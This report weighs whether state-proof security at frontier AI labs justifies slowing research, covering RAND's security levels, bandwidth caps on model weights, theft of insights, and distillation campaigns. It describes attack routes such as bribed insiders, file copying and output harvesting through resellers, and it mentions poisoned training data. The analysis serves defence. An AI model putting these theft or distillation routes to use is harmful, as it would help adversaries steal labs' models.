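# Is security against state attackers worth slowing frontier AI research?

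## What would it take to keep a state from stealing a frontier AI model?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Foreign intelligence agencies have good reason to want what these labs make, and the measures that might keep the agencies out (isolated computers, vetted staff, limits on who may talk to whom) also slow research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that American labs should accept the slowdown because otherwise China can steal their lead. Others answer that secrecy drives away too much talent and prevents too much collaboration, or that Chinese labs will keep pace anyway.

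Whether the trade makes sense depends first on what such security consists of, and on whether anyone can build it.

A thief might want a model's weights or the algorithmic insights behind it. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model without any restrictions its maker placed on its use. Algorithmic insights, which Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic secrets, are the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. The two need different defences, mostly because they differ in size. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that an insight may be a few lines of code, and that insights sit in documents, conversations and people's heads, so a lab cannot lock them up as one file.

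Most of the debate takes its vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American policy research organisation. The report covers only the weights, for two reasons. First, the weights concentrate everything that went into a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), so a thief who has the weights avoids nearly all the training cost. Second, the weights are easier to guard than knowledge of how the model works, because few people need to read the file itself, while many researchers and engineers need that knowledge.

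### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts: government information-security staff, industry security specialists, current and former frontier lab staff, and two insider-threat specialists. It used these interviews and published literature to compile 38 attack vectors (distinct routes towards a model's weights) in nine categories. Several categories cover ordinary hacking. Others cover physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, eavesdropping on equipment, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing agents as job candidates. A lab with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed employee, because defences against one category of attack don't protect against the others.

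The experts then estimated how often a single operation using each method would succeed against an ordinary technology company. They counted any real step towards the weights as a success, even if it fell short of the whole theft. For the strongest attackers, they put the success rate of every human-intelligence method above 80 percent. Eight of the 38 routes are probably open to states but out of reach for criminals and insiders, so a company that has worried only about criminals may not have considered them.

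RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the effort behind one operation, and defines a security level to match each.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Effort behind the attack | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
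| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far less money but real access | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | About 100 specialists, a year, with state infrastructure | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 experts, years of work, skills years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion |

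The leading states can mount more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. SL5 therefore matters only if stealing a particular model is among the few things an intelligence service wants most. RAND also describes SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them, so "state-proof security" means only that theft would probably fail.

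RAND sets a benchmark for each level, a list of minimum measures that includes everything from the levels below. SL1 and SL2 amount to good ordinary practice. At SL3, a lab starts to guard against theft by its own employees. Staff can reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard, no more than 20 people can make a copy, and the lab rescreens those with access every six months. The lab also maintains two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails.

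At SL4 the lab uses hardware instead of software for the most critical jobs, including a physical limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. No one may bring a phone inside. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have direct experience of state hackers, and it can veto decisions about products and the workplace. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

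SL5 doubles the layers again, to eight, because attackers at this level may know of many software flaws that nobody else has discovered. The weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside tamper-proof devices that can run the model but cannot release the file. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. The company makes its own equipment and software or gets them from a very short list of trusted suppliers. If someone loses an encryption key, the data it protects are lost too, and if the system breaks down, it stays down until staff can repair it within the security rules.

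### SL5 as a building plan

The SL5 Task Force has been trying to turn RAND's benchmark, which is a list, into something a lab could build. The task force is a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together lab security engineers, government specialists and data-centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft, limited to the measures that need years of preparation. It is meant for a lab close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab gains more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it can take that model off the internet.

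The proposed lab does its sensitive work on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. The network may link several buildings, including ordinary research offices, over encrypted lines. Each line uses two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, in case one has a hidden flaw. Machines can access the weights of protected models only in "weight enclaves" inside this network. Code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs in an enclave, and nobody may write and try out code interactively there. Experiments that don't need the weights run elsewhere on the isolated network under looser rules, so that research can move faster.

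All of this sits in shielded facilities built to the US government's rules for its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned, and the racks in the enclaves must weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Staff are divided into five tiers, and everyone fills in a background disclosure modelled on the form for American security clearances. Employees in the third tier and above report foreign contacts, those in the fourth and fifth also give notice of travel, and those in the fifth accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job. Only fifth-tier staff may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must enter in pairs.

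The enclaves' last line of defence is a cap on outbound bandwidth. A model's answers are small and its weights are huge, so a lab can leave enough bandwidth for the answers but far too little for the weights. In its SL4 benchmark, RAND suggests that all connections together let out no more than, say, 5 percent of the weights' size in a year. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes a year, so a thief who took over the whole connection undetected would still need 20 years to copy the weights. RAND advises a generous margin, since a partial or compressed copy might be good enough for a thief. If a tenth of the file would do, the theft would take only two years, and the lab would have to set the cap lower.

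This is a strong defence, because it works even when every other one has failed. But it assumes that anything the lab legitimately needs to send out is far smaller than the weights, which isn't true when a lab trains one model across several data centres. Each site processes its own share of the data and computes gradients, the corrections to apply to the weights. There is roughly one correction per weight, so a full set of gradients is about as large as the model, and in conventional training the sites exchange them after every step. A connection that can carry the gradients can also carry the weights. Under a 5 percent cap, a single full exchange would use up 20 years of allowance.

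Thiergart and colleagues therefore keep each enclave within one facility and forbid network links between enclaves. Anything above the cap travels on encrypted disks. They concede that this may make training across sites infeasible, and suggest a speculative workaround using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), in which the sites synchronise once a day by physical delivery. They would also welcome evidence that long-distance links can be secured against a state. Until then, a lab with chips at several sites would have to bring them together or change how it trains.

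The cap does very little to protect insights. A few lines of code fit under any cap loose enough to allow useful work, and an employee can memorize them. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force with Philip Reiner, said in a talk that insights are much harder to secure than weights (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). The draft's physical rules have a narrower version for labs that want to protect only weights and keys, and a broader one for labs that also want to protect research methods, so a lab could in principle reach SL5 for its weights and still leak its methods.

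### Can a private lab get there?

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." According to its summary, nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and the missing measures might take around five years to develop and deploy. RAND recommended starting early on three of them: physical bandwidth limits, isolated networks for training and research, and a secure device that holds the weights and lets users query the model. The device matters most for a lab that wants to keep selling its best model, but RAND knew of no working example. A year later Thiergart still listed it as an open question whether a lab at SL5 could keep serving a model. The 2026 draft mostly avoids the problem by planning for internal use.

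The task force's goal is more modest than universal SL5. It wants labs to prepare so that by 2028 or 2029 a lab can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That timeline fits RAND's rough estimate of five years, but only if work on the slow parts starts well before anyone is sure of needing them. A lab cannot add shielding to a finished data centre in six months, and chip designers have to build in security features before a chip is manufactured.

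The clearest gap is in chips. The draft calls for AI processors that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical possession of the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs don't account for physical attacks. It is uncertain whether suitable chips will arrive in time. Another gap is in screening incoming data, which may contain hidden content meant to corrupt a model during training. The draft requires this screening but acknowledges that no known method works against a sophisticated attacker.

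The target date may also be too late. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and the draft is written for that moment. The Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the task force, says on its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that on the default path labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that private labs can secure a model against states only with government help. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought China would probably get the weights despite an all-out private effort, if it made stealing them its first priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the odds below 10%. This is one person's estimate with no published reasoning, and Aschenbrenner says he is not an expert on the matter. His list of advantages governments have over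 companies is more persuasive. Governments can vet people intrusively and imprison those who leak, and their agencies know from their own practice how states attack.

The task force's open questions partly support his view. It does not know whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a state, or whether a company gains any real assurance by certifying its own facilities. Laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely a lab can monitor staff. The best network encryptors are available only to the government and its contractors. RAND, too, thought that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

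But the government can help labs without running them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes arrangements in which labs stay private while the government tests their defences and opens its vetting programmes to them. Thiergart also thinks that SL5, unlike the levels below it, needs industry and government to work together, but she warns against copying government practice wholesale, because clearances take too long, many of the labs' best engineers are foreign citizens, and few would move to a guarded site in the desert. Government ownership doesn't guarantee security either. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. On this evidence, a private lab cannot reach SL5 alone, but the case that the state must run the lab is much weaker.

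Security specialists disagree about whether a lab could keep a state out. Opinions among RAND's interviewees ranged from the view that the SL3 benchmark already suffices against everyone to the claim that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. More interviews would probably not settle the disagreement, because most operations of this kind never become public, which leaves the successes out of the record, and no lab can hire a thousand experts for several years to test its defenses. A lab could lock the weights in a vault, but they are useful only when the model is running, and a model that does research all day needs people, code and data going in and results coming out.

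Nobody can certify a system as state-proof, as the sceptics say and RAND concedes in its wording, but the measures can still help. An operation that has to get past a bandwidth cap and paired staff takes more resources and time than one that needs a single stolen password, and it gives the defenders more chances to notice. That is enough to support Aschenbrenner's argument. In 2024 he did not think China was yet making its most extreme effort, and he asked only that American labs stay ahead of the effort it was making then.

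## Would secrecy keep a lab ahead of its Chinese rivals?

The chapter "Lock Down the Labs" in Situational Awareness estimates that American labs' secrets would be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power to China. Aschenbrenner expected those labs to be years ahead by default, and he estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a two-year lead is worth about ten times more computing power, and a four-year lead about a hundred times more. He thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, in which case one year of leaked insights would cancel their effect.

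More computing power might not make up for lacking some insights. In 2024 labs were running short of text to train on, and Aschenbrenner expected them to get past this "data wall" with a new method, probably some form of reinforcement learning. A country without that method would be unable to get past the wall, however many chips it bought.

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States would be better off with strict security even if it slowed every American lab by 10 percent. Even if no lab would want to slow down alone, he argues, a lead that grows at 90 percent speed is better for the country than no lead, "with everything instantly stolen."

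He argues that a slight lead, which some people think America would keep even with the leaks, is dangerous. A lead of one to two years would let the leader spend an extra six months making sure that a superintelligent system is safe, but with a lead of only one to two months it would have to race. China might also build power plants and data centres faster, so it could win with equal algorithms.

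This step depends on the leader spending its lead on safety, which nothing forces it to do. It also depends on timing. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, warned that if superintelligence is much further off than Aschenbrenner thinks, emergency measures such as limits on foreign researchers would needlessly stifle collaboration. He based his longer timeline largely on the claim that language models cannot reason, which now looks weak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, accepts that a lab gains nothing by speeding up its software work while China can steal the weights. But he sees little evidence that China would be more reckless, and he doesn't accept that cooperation is hopeless.

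Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that the government will eventually demand extreme security, and that a lab that has tightened gradually will lose less time than one that has to do everything at once. If that demand never comes, tightening early just adds delay. Still, the first measures may not slow the lab much. Quantitative trading firms often keep their secrets for years, even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. Aschenbrenner guesses that only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any given breakthrough, so the lab could watch those people closely and leave most others alone.

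### How large a slowdown would pay for itself?

The comparison "90 percent against 0 percent" leaves out whatever the rival discovers without stealing. The following illustration is original to this report, and its numbers are hypothetical, chosen to show how the tradeoff works because nobody has measured the real ones.

Let g be the leader's yearly progress and h the progress the rival makes independently, both in OOMs. Without any leaks, the lead grows by g − h a year. Let f be the share of that growth that would leak without strict security but not with it. An unsecured leader then gains (1 − f) × (g − h) a year on its rival. A secured leader loses a share s of its own speed and gains g × (1 − s) − h. The secured leader does better only if

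s < f × (1 − h/g).

Suppose the leader advances by g = 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, as Aschenbrenner assumes, and the rival by h = 0.35. Without leaks, the lead could grow by 0.15 OOM a year. A 10 percent slowdown would reduce that growth by 0.05 OOM, or a third, because only the leader slows down. Security is still worth the slowdown if leaks would otherwise erase all of the lead's growth, but if they would erase only a third, the lead grows at the same rate either way.

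| Rival's independent progress (OOM a year) | Largest slowdown worth accepting if all the growth would leak (f = 1) | If a third would leak (f = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.35 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.45 | 10% | 3% |

Aschenbrenner's comparison belongs in the top row, in the column where everything leaks, because it assumes a rival that steals everything (f = 1) and invents nothing (h = 0). On those assumptions, any slowdown short of a complete stop is worth it. The largest slowdown worth accepting falls quickly as the rival becomes more competent, and whether a 10 percent slowdown is worth it depends on f and h, which are both hard to observe.

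The formula also leaves out some benefits of security. It covers only the growth of the lead, but a thief can also take the lead a lab already has. If that lead is 0.3 OOM and a third of it would leak, security saves 0.1 OOM at once, as much as a 10 percent slowdown would lose in two years. Theft of model weights would be worse. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear is that China steals a model able to do AI research just before that research speeds up, which would wipe out the whole lead in one operation.

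Theft by other states matters too, since Russia, Iran or North Korea could do great harm with a stolen model without ever catching up. Aschenbrenner points out that the United States works hard to keep nuclear weapons from small states whose arsenals would never match its own. The formula also leaves out the value of safety. An isolated network helps contain a misbehaving model as well as keep out spies, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might count the slowdown as a benefit.

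### Would China find the same ideas anyway?

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview held on the day the essays came out, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Aschenbrenner were really discussing the size of h. Patel asked why Chinese researchers would struggle to find the next breakthrough if it is simple enough to fit on a napkin, and what there would be to copy if it depends on the intuition of an exceptional researcher such as OpenAI's Alec Radford. Export controls also make copying harder, since Chinese labs use somewhat different chips and would have to rework stolen code.

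Aschenbrenner answered that a breakthrough has several layers. The basic approach is quick to explain and easy to steal. Next come the many details that a lab has to get right. The last layer is the engineering that makes a huge training run work. People learn much of it only by doing it, but he thought China would manage that part on its own. Patel asked why China could work out the engineering but not the reinforcement learning. Aschenbrenner said "I don't know" and turned to the German atomic bomb project.

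In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and Fermi agreed. In Germany in early 1941, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to use as a moderator. The Germans had no published result to check his against, and they chose heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed the project.

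The story shows that secrecy can work, but the conditions were favorable. The rival had made an error that publication would have corrected. One bad measurement could mislead a small project, but several Chinese companies now train frontier models, and they are less likely to all make the same mistake. Fermi's silence also barely slowed American work, because his colleagues could still use the result he kept out of print. The story is therefore a good argument for not publishing, though the leading labs had mostly stopped publishing by 2024 anyway. It is a weaker argument for measures that slow down a lab's own staff.

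Patel cited a story from the historian Richard Rhodes about Soviet physicists who wanted to build a better atomic bomb than the American one. The secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, ordered them to copy the American design or see their families killed. Patel took this as a case of parallel invention, in which many people can see the next step at once because of the state of the technology. By the end, at least, the Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without the stolen design. Aschenbrenner replied that locked-down labs would put America two years ahead, and that even six months would matter enormously once AI does the research. Patel doubted the two-year figure. Their disagreement depends on how long a well-kept secret would last, and neither had evidence for that.

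Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in an open letter in July 2024 that closing models would not keep them from China, because states are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from being able to prevent the theft. He concluded that America's adversaries would get closed models while universities and small companies went without. Aschenbrenner agrees with nearly all of the premises. But poor security in 2024 is a reason to give up only if labs can't improve it, and limits on outgoing data are meant to stop thieves from copying a model onto a thumb drive.

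Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended openness by arguing that it speeds everyone up. When the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025, he pointed out that it had built on open research and open models, and that others could now build on its work. His argument describes well how h grows, but it doesn't give an American government a reason to want that growth.

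Meta has since moved away from Zuckerberg's position. In July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and in April 2026 it launched its flagship model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights. LeCun left at the end of 2025 to found his own company and still argues for open research.

### What has leaked since 2024?

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that within 12 to 24 months American labs would develop the key breakthroughs for human-level AI and leak them to China. That period ended in June 2026.

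Aschenbrenner's main example of a theft was the already public case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who had copied confidential files into Apple's Notes application, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. According to The Standard, in *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, prosecutors said he began about three years after joining Google in 2019, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. The files ran to thousands of pages and described the chips and software Google uses to train large models. Aschenbrenner thinks Google caught Ding only because he was careless afterwards.

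A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. The theft counts stood. Miller (2026) reported that Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing. His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, passed on or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026).

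The case is strong evidence that one employee with no special skill could steal valuable files from a company that Aschenbrenner thought had the best security of any AI lab. But it does little to support his forecast, because the thefts came before it, the files were more about infrastructure than the insights he was worried about, and the court found no proof of a link to the Chinese state.

DeepSeek offers a better test, because it obtained the kind of method that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and hid the raw reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1, and a paper explaining its method. During training, the model wrote several answers to each problem. An automatic check scored them, mainly on whether the mathematics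 or code was right, and training reinforced those that scored above the average for that problem. DeepSeek trained one version without any worked examples of reasoning.

China got past the data wall well within the forecast period, but nobody has shown publicly that it did so by stealing the method. R1 looks more like Patel's parallel invention. OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning worked, so every competitor knew where to look, and a capable team worked out the remaining details in a few months. A secret theft could have left the same public record, but proving espionage would take evidence beyond R1's release date.

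In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. That is much shorter than the lead of several years that Aschenbrenner expected secrecy to preserve. The gap is also some evidence against "everything instantly stolen," although a lab that steals every insight could still lag because it has too few chips. A follower that stays seven months behind for years must be progressing about as fast as the leader, but the gap alone can't show how much of that progress comes from its own work, published papers or theft.

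### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can buy access to the service and doesn't need the weights.

The US government now treats distillation as a main source of Chinese progress. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly went through cloud providers and grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations," shared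 premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a lab blocked one. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work and say DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation.

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, its general-purpose model. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but it could not have used them for the original R1. In the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek said that some of the web pages its base model had learned from contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not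 included such material on purpose.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, said that distillation is a common practice that American companies also use on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's self-reliance but said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times's *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Neither addressed the specific claims about accounts and resellers.

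A similar dispute arose in July over Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI. White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that the evidence was missing, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). A company can invent a better model design and still train the model partly on answers from a competitor's, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed.

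SL5 for weights would not stop distillation, because it protects the weight file, and distillation uses the outputs the lab deliberately sends out. The bandwidth cap would not stop it either. In RAND's example, the cap lets a one-terabyte model send out 50 gigabytes a year. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so that allowance covers about 12 billion tokens, enough for a large distillation campaign. A service with hundreds of millions of users can send out more than that in a day, so the cap would cut off ordinary customers long before it stopped a rival who collected outputs slowly.

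To defend against distillation, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advise labs to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with other labs and cloud companies, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A lab can also hide its model's reasoning or delay the model's release. None of these measures requires guarded buildings or compartmentalized research, but altered answers could harm customers whom the lab mistakes for copiers.

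Distillation counts as part of h because the rival keeps this source of progress however well the lab guards its files. If distillation raises h from 0.35 to 0.45, the largest slowdown worth accepting falls from 30 percent to 10 percent, even if everything else would leak. The effect is much smaller for a model that a lab uses only internally. Outsiders can't query such a model, so a rival has to steal the weights or the methods, and strict security makes a difference there.

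## How much would strict security slow research?

Nobody seems to have measured how much security against state attackers would slow an AI lab. Aschenbrenner chose his 10 percent figure to illustrate an argument. The labs could compare their output before and after a new restriction, but they have published no such comparison.

The closest figures are old ones from American defence and intelligence work. *Understanding Security Costs* (Joint Security Commission, 1994) put direct security spending at 1 to 3 percent of operating costs in ordinary classified programmes, and at 3 to 10 percent in programmes whose existence the government does not acknowledge. One manager of a secret programme thought the share could reach 40 percent. Even in unclassified work, locks and guards accounted for 0.5 to 1 percent.

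A rich AI lab could easily pay these sums, but the figures leave out delay, which the commission thought might cost far more than the visible items. In one of its examples, a contractor needed to move 170 people who already had clearances onto a Defense Intelligence Agency contract. The agency demanded new personal histories and judged every case again, and after six months it had processed 32 people. At that rate, processing all 170 would have taken more than two and a half years, much longer than the seven months or so by which Chinese labs have lately trailed American ones.

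In an AI lab, the slowdown would come from smaller delays. A member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describes them in *Implications of the AI security gap*. Researchers would have to wait for someone to approve an experiment or a tool, or to unlock a workspace after a false alarm. They couldn't export much data, in case it revealed something about the weights. They would also see fewer of other teams' results and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. The essay gives no figure for the slowdown, but its author thinks that many people in the field badly underestimate it and that labs should accept it.

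The slowdown depends heavily on how many people the restrictions affect. In a hypothetical lab, if an approval rule adds a sixth day to experiments that take a team five working days, the team completes 17 percent fewer experiments a year, a loss well above Aschenbrenner's 10 percent. But if only a third of the lab's teams work under the rule, the lab as a whole loses under 6 percent, and less if people have other work to do while they wait.

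The essay suggests that safety research would suffer more than other research, because so much of it involves experimenting on the most capable model available, and a lab can't give many people access to that model without raising the risk of theft. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because he wants the lead partly to give the leader time to make its systems safe.

### Guarding a file and guarding an idea

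A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but Thiergart said in 2025 that some labs still sometimes kept them on researchers' own hardware. Moving those weights to guarded servers would inconvenience the people who used them on that hardware and make little difference to anyone else. Stricter rules at SL5 would heavily burden staff who train models or study their inner workings, but many other employees never need access to the weights.

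Far more people know a lab's insights. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about a race to superhuman AI, Dean (2025) estimated that around 1,000 employees of a leading American lab had broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory.

A lab might therefore choose strong protection for its weights and much weaker protection for its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for this, giving the example of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. Most of the researchers' working day would stay the same, but the lab would be betting that rivals either can't use its methods or will soon discover them anyway.

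### What the higher levels would change

The RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published in July 2026, is the most detailed account of what protecting insights would involve. It is based on a two-day workshop that ten experts attended in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten more contributed separately. Participants filled in worksheets on which attacks were feasible and which defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

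The study lists 44 attack vectors. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier work on model weights, and six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation, and exploiting what former employees know. These methods are of little use for stealing terabytes of weights. The experts ranked human intelligence operations as the most serious threat and thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords.

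ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, including sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it. Researchers would start to notice restrictions at ISL3.

| Level | New restrictions | Effect on the lab |
|---|---|---|
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements; no personal devices for AI research; software that watches for unusual behaviour | Noticeable, but familiar to defence contractors |
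| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; no AI coding assistants that run on outside servers; remote work only from approved fixed locations; strict rules on foreign travel; review of publications and social media | Likely to reshape how the lab operates |
| ISL5 | No remote work on protected insights; no staff shared between top compartments; travel restrictions; living quarters on site | Security comes before keeping systems running, with no exceptions in emergencies |

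The ban on sharing staff between top compartments may slow research more than anything else in the table. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who understands both a new model design and a new training method may notice that one interferes with the other. At ISL5, a lab that put the design and the method in separate top compartments would have nobody who understood both.

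Automation could reduce this slowdown. Dean expects labs to cut the number of people with access to recent secrets from about 2,000 to 200 once AI systems do much of the research, since separating people slows research less when they no longer do most of the work. Labs would then need to compartmentalize the AI systems too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show users things they have no permission to see.

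The experts generally agreed that strict security was necessary and that it would be a heavy burden, whichever they emphasised. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the burden in a particular organisation. Most participants from intelligence backgrounds considered physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money.

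That is useful evidence that the slowdown would be large, but it doesn't show whether research would slow by 5 percent or 50. The experts rated attacks and defences and did not estimate how much research would be lost. Of the 20 participants, only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety; most of the others worked in some branch of security. Security experts are not necessarily good judges of how much research a lab loses when two of its teams are no longer allowed to talk to each other.

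### Which theft would hurt more?

Whether to adopt ISL5 depends on how valuable a stolen insight is. Someone who steals weights can run the model at once, but it becomes outdated, whereas an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had learned the method before its publication could have made each of their later models much more useful.

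The thief would still need chips, data and good engineers. The study cites the same yearly tripling from better algorithms that Aschenbrenner assumes, and an estimate that labs increase the computing power they use for training about fivefold each year. In orders of magnitude, the yearly gain is roughly 0.48 from algorithms and 0.70 from computing power. On these figures, a rival that stole every new algorithm would get only about two-fifths of the leader's yearly gain and would have to supply the rest itself, whereas a rival that stole the weights would get the results of both the algorithms and the computing power.

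In a long race between well-equipped countries, losing insights is probably worse than losing weights, because China has the chips and engineers to use the insights repeatedly. A small state or a criminal group would get more from weights. Losing weights may also become worse for the big rivals once a model can do AI research, since whoever steals that model can use it to produce new insights, as Aschenbrenner fears. That favours protecting the weights of such a model first, which is also easier than protecting insights.

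Some insights give a lab an advantage for weeks and others for years, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. If a lab put everything into compartments, its researchers would be less able to discuss all their ideas, even those that rivals were about to find.

### What secretive companies have found

OpenAI has tried a mild version of this. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to the company, reported a policy called "information tenting." While OpenAI was developing o1, only staff with access to the project could discuss it in shared office spaces, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that OpenAI also kept systems offline unless someone approved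 a connection, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that it vetted staff more closely.

The tenting policy frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, and OpenAI later refined it. All these accounts go back to the same newspaper report, and none includes an estimate of the time lost. OpenAI still released o1 first despite the tenting, but the policy did not keep DeepSeek from catching up with R1 within months.

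Trading firms keep valuable secrets without shielded rooms. Renaissance Technologies, perhaps the most successful of them, binds its staff to strict confidentiality, but its founder Jim Simons credited much of its success to an open atmosphere in which researchers knew what their colleagues were doing. This arrangement does little to slow research because teams can still share their work within the firm.

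It also depends on the law. Many trading firms pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months, and they sue when someone leaves with a strategy. Jane Street sued in 2024, accusing two former traders of taking a lucrative options strategy to a rival, Millennium; the parties settled that December. California, where most of the leading AI labs are, does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for competitors. The threat of a lawsuit also does not deter a foreign intelligence service.

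The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos had guards and a fence but was fairly open inside. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, insisted on a regular colloquium where scientists could hear about work outside their own groups, although General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, preferred that they know only what their own jobs required. The bomb was ready within about two and a half years of the laboratory's opening, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. No one can know whether stricter internal secrecy would have protected enough information to justify any delay it caused.

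### Vetting and foreign researchers

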